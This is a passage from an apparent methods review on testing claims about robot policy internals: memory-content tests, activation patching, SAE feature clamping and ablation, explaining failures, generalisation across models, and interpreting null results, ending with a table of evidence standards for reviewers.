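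None of the experiments with learned memory banks showed that the policy used the relevant fact, but this does not show that the policies ignore it. The Remember Color task displayed the cube again in the second attempt, so the robot did not need to remember its colour. The policy also succeeded in only 34.0% of attempts with three cubes and 23.5% with five, close to the 33.3% and 20.0% expected from guessing. When a policy barely uses colour from any source, it is hard to detect whether it takes colour from memory. In 17% to 30% of rollouts, depending on the condition, at least one memory query did not retrieve an intact replacement record.

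A useful test of content therefore requires a task that depends on the fact and a replacement that reaches the part of the policy that would use it. Luo and colleagues built the ChainBench benchmark to meet the first requirement. In one episode, the robot sees which drawer contains an object. Later episodes add other records to its memory, and finally it must choose between closed drawers that look the same wherever the object is. Without memory, the system chose correctly in 53.0% of 202 trials. With its full memory, it chose correctly in all of them, and task success rose from 39.1% to 74.3%.

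They then tested replacements on a simple scripted program that reads such records and picks a drawer. Last-digit edits and fact-preserving swaps changed none of its 401 decisions, while fact-changing swaps changed all 401. This positive control shows that the comparison can detect the use of a fact. But the scripted reader is not a neural policy, and the experiment scored its decisions without running the robot.

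The same design works for activations inside a network. To test whether a layer encodes which side a bowl is on, a researcher can record donor activations with the bowl on the left and on the right, under varied lighting and arm positions. In a live scene with the bowl on the left, inserting a left-hand donor preserves the encoded side, while inserting a right-hand donor changes it. Later layers must still receive information from the live scene after the edit, or the experiment becomes another open-loop replay.

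The direction of the change also matters. A donor with the bowl on the right is better evidence if it makes the arm go right than if it only makes the arm miss, but counting altered outcomes gives both results the same weight. The bowl's side must also vary across donors independently of anything else that could explain the movement, such as which object is on that side.

### Check an explanation with a clamp

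Some researchers use internal features to explain why a robot failed, which combines several of these claims. The method of Ahmed and colleagues, called MIND, works in four steps:

1. It gives an SAE feature a name, such as "the gripper closes next", only if that fact is true in at least 90% of the moments when the feature fires, including in episodes not used to choose the name.
2. During a rollout, a linear model scores how much the named features' activity resembles that in failed rollouts, and raises an alarm when the score stays high.
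3. Because the score is a sum, MIND can calculate how much each named concept contributed to the alarm.
4. A language model turns the main contributions into a short note, for example that the policy chose to close its gripper while the feature for being near the bowl was still inactive.

The feature names come from correlations, so Ahmed and colleagues also clamp features in separate rollouts to check that the policy acts through them. They clamp features named for decisions, such as moving in a given direction, but not features named for facts about the scene, such as the gripper being near the bowl. In the example, clamping could verify that a closing feature affects the gripper, but it would not show whether the other feature represents the bowl's distance in a way the policy uses.

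A clamp also cannot show what caused a particular failure. A feature may be able to close the gripper yet have played no part in a missed grasp, which might have come from a poor approach. The notes are often wrong about the type of failure. They matched the category recorded by the simulator in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about as often as a mechanical rule applied to the same features. On the physical robot, they were right in 3 of the 8 scorable stove-task failures, and Ahmed and colleagues ran no clamp tests there.

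A direct test of an explanation is to rerun the policy from the starting states that led to failure and correct the supposed cause. If the gripper closes too early, the researcher can suppress the closing feature until the hand reaches the bowl. The explanation gains support if this prevents more failures than a control edit of the same size and timing. The researcher also needs to compare the corrected rollouts with unedited reruns, because some failures disappear by chance.

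This would work for detecting a harmful decision, but the sign of the edit needs checking first. In π0.5, raising a feature named for a movement made the arm move in the opposite direction, so a correction based on the name alone could make the failure worse.

### Other tasks, robots and training runs

A claim that an effect holds across starting states, SAEs or trained policies requires testing more than one of each. Jin and colleagues retested their π0.5 expert features on 100 new combinations of task and starting state, and the two features that had stopped every rollout did so again. They also repeated the feature selection with two newly trained SAEs and again found large drops, so the effect does not depend on one set of starts or one SAE. However, all these tests used the same trained policy, so they don't establish whether retraining the policy would produce a similar mechanism.

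Few public models can be used to test whether a mechanism recurs across training runs. Kousar and Zia could not measure variation between runs because the developers had released only one trained network per model size. Even if three out of three independently trained policies show a mechanism, the exact 95% interval for the share of training runs that produce it extends down to 29%.

Results from one architecture may not carry over to another. Grant and colleagues found that at most layers of the π0.5 expert and GR00T N1.5, ablating a single feature lowered success by at least 50 percentage points in 40% or more of the tested feature-task pairs. At almost every layer of OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and SmolVLA, fewer than 10% of pairs showed a drop that large. The claim that single features can disable a robot policy would therefore hold for the first two models, but not for most features in the other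 three.

Comparing mechanisms across policies also requires matching their features, since a feature's number identifies it only within its own SAE. Researchers can match features by when they fire and what editing them does. Jin and colleagues did something similar with new SAEs trained for a fine-tuned π0.5 running on a physical arm. Stronger suppression of selected features at layer 17 left the hand farther from the chips named in the instruction. This replicates the general finding that expert features affect behaviour, but it does not test the features found in simulation on another body.

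### What a null result permits

Grant and colleagues found that ablating a single feature had no effect on success in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations. They consider this consistent with redundancy, where several features carry the same concept. That may be right, but an ablation could also have no effect for several other reasons.

| Possible reason | Follow-up test | Result that supports it |
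|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: other components do the same job | Ablate a group of related components together, along with a size-matched group edit | The group edit does much more harm than the single edits combined, and more than its control |
| Feedback: the policy corrects the effect | Probe recorded states, then replay unedited observations through the edited network | The action changes at a fixed observation, but the rollout recovers |
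| Inactive branch: the edit removed nothing, or cannot reach the action | Log the length of the added vector, then write a large value at the site | The added vector is zero, or even a large value leaves the action unchanged |
| Low power: there were too few rollouts | Compute the interval for the effect and run more pairs | The interval includes effects large enough to matter |

The component may also have no role in the task. Grant and colleagues chose features by how strongly their activity differed between tasks with and without a concept, and a feature's activity can differ in this way without affecting the action.

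The check for an inactive branch, such as the humanoid's depth branch, comes first because it needs no new rollouts if the experimenter logged the edits. It also detects when the experimenter has scaled an SAE feature that never fires during the task.

Low power is also easy to check for. Jin and colleagues used five rollouts per task for each feature in their main zeroing experiments. If an edit lowers the success rate on one task from 100% to 80%, all five rollouts still succeed 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Their averages over 40 tasks are much more precise, but a null result for one feature on one task is weak evidence that the edit has no effect.

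Redundancy takes the most work to establish, because the researcher has to guess which components duplicate each other. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 features, so testing every pair is rarely practical. Features with similar directions or the same name are a sensible place to start.

A larger group edit is also a larger disturbance, so it needs its own control. Jin and colleagues had no such control when they zeroed 16 random backbone features together, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from the size of the edit. Kousar and Zia ran one in MambaVision-T. Removing all six attention blocks lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the losses from removing each block separately. Shuffled edits to the same blocks lowered it by 7.8 points, 2.5 times the sum of the losses from shuffling each block separately. They used the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage of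 the network, so that the edits still reinforced one another as the real ones did. The gap between the real and shuffled results is good evidence that the blocks share work that single ablations miss.

If none of the follow-up tests finds an effect, the researcher can still claim that any effect is small, for example that fully zeroing this feature changes success on these tasks by less than 5 points. That bound comes from the interval in an equivalence test. No such experiment can justify the stronger claim that the policy does not use this feature.

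### A table for reviewers

The rows below assume that the hook passes its acceptance check and that the researcher chose the outcome measure in advance.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The edit changes behaviour here | An effect in paired rollouts that exceeds the noise floor, with the site, value, strength and schedule reported | Whether any edit of that size would do the same |
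| The component is necessary | Ablation with two suitable replacement values, and clearly less damage from several size-matched edits, including high-variance directions | Whether a retrained policy could manage without it |
| It is necessary for one task or event in particular | The evidence for necessity, plus a clearly smaller drop on other tasks | Which property of the task it serves |
| The component is sufficient | Activation within the normal range evokes the behaviour where the unedited policy rarely shows it, matched edits do not, and the policy still responds to the scene | Whether the policy normally produces the behaviour this way |
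| The component carries a particular variable | Fact-changing replacements move behaviour towards the new fact, and fact-preserving ones do not, in a task that requires the fact | Whether other components carry it too |
| The component caused a failure | Correcting it from the same starting states prevents more failures than unedited reruns and matched edits do | Whether it causes other failures of the same type |
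| The mechanism is general | Repetition on tasks, robots or independently trained policies that played no part in finding it, with a separate result for each | Cases unlike those tested |
| The component has no important effect | An active site that reaches the action, group ablations, tests for compensation, and an equivalence interval within a margin set in advance | Smaller effects, and effects in other situations |
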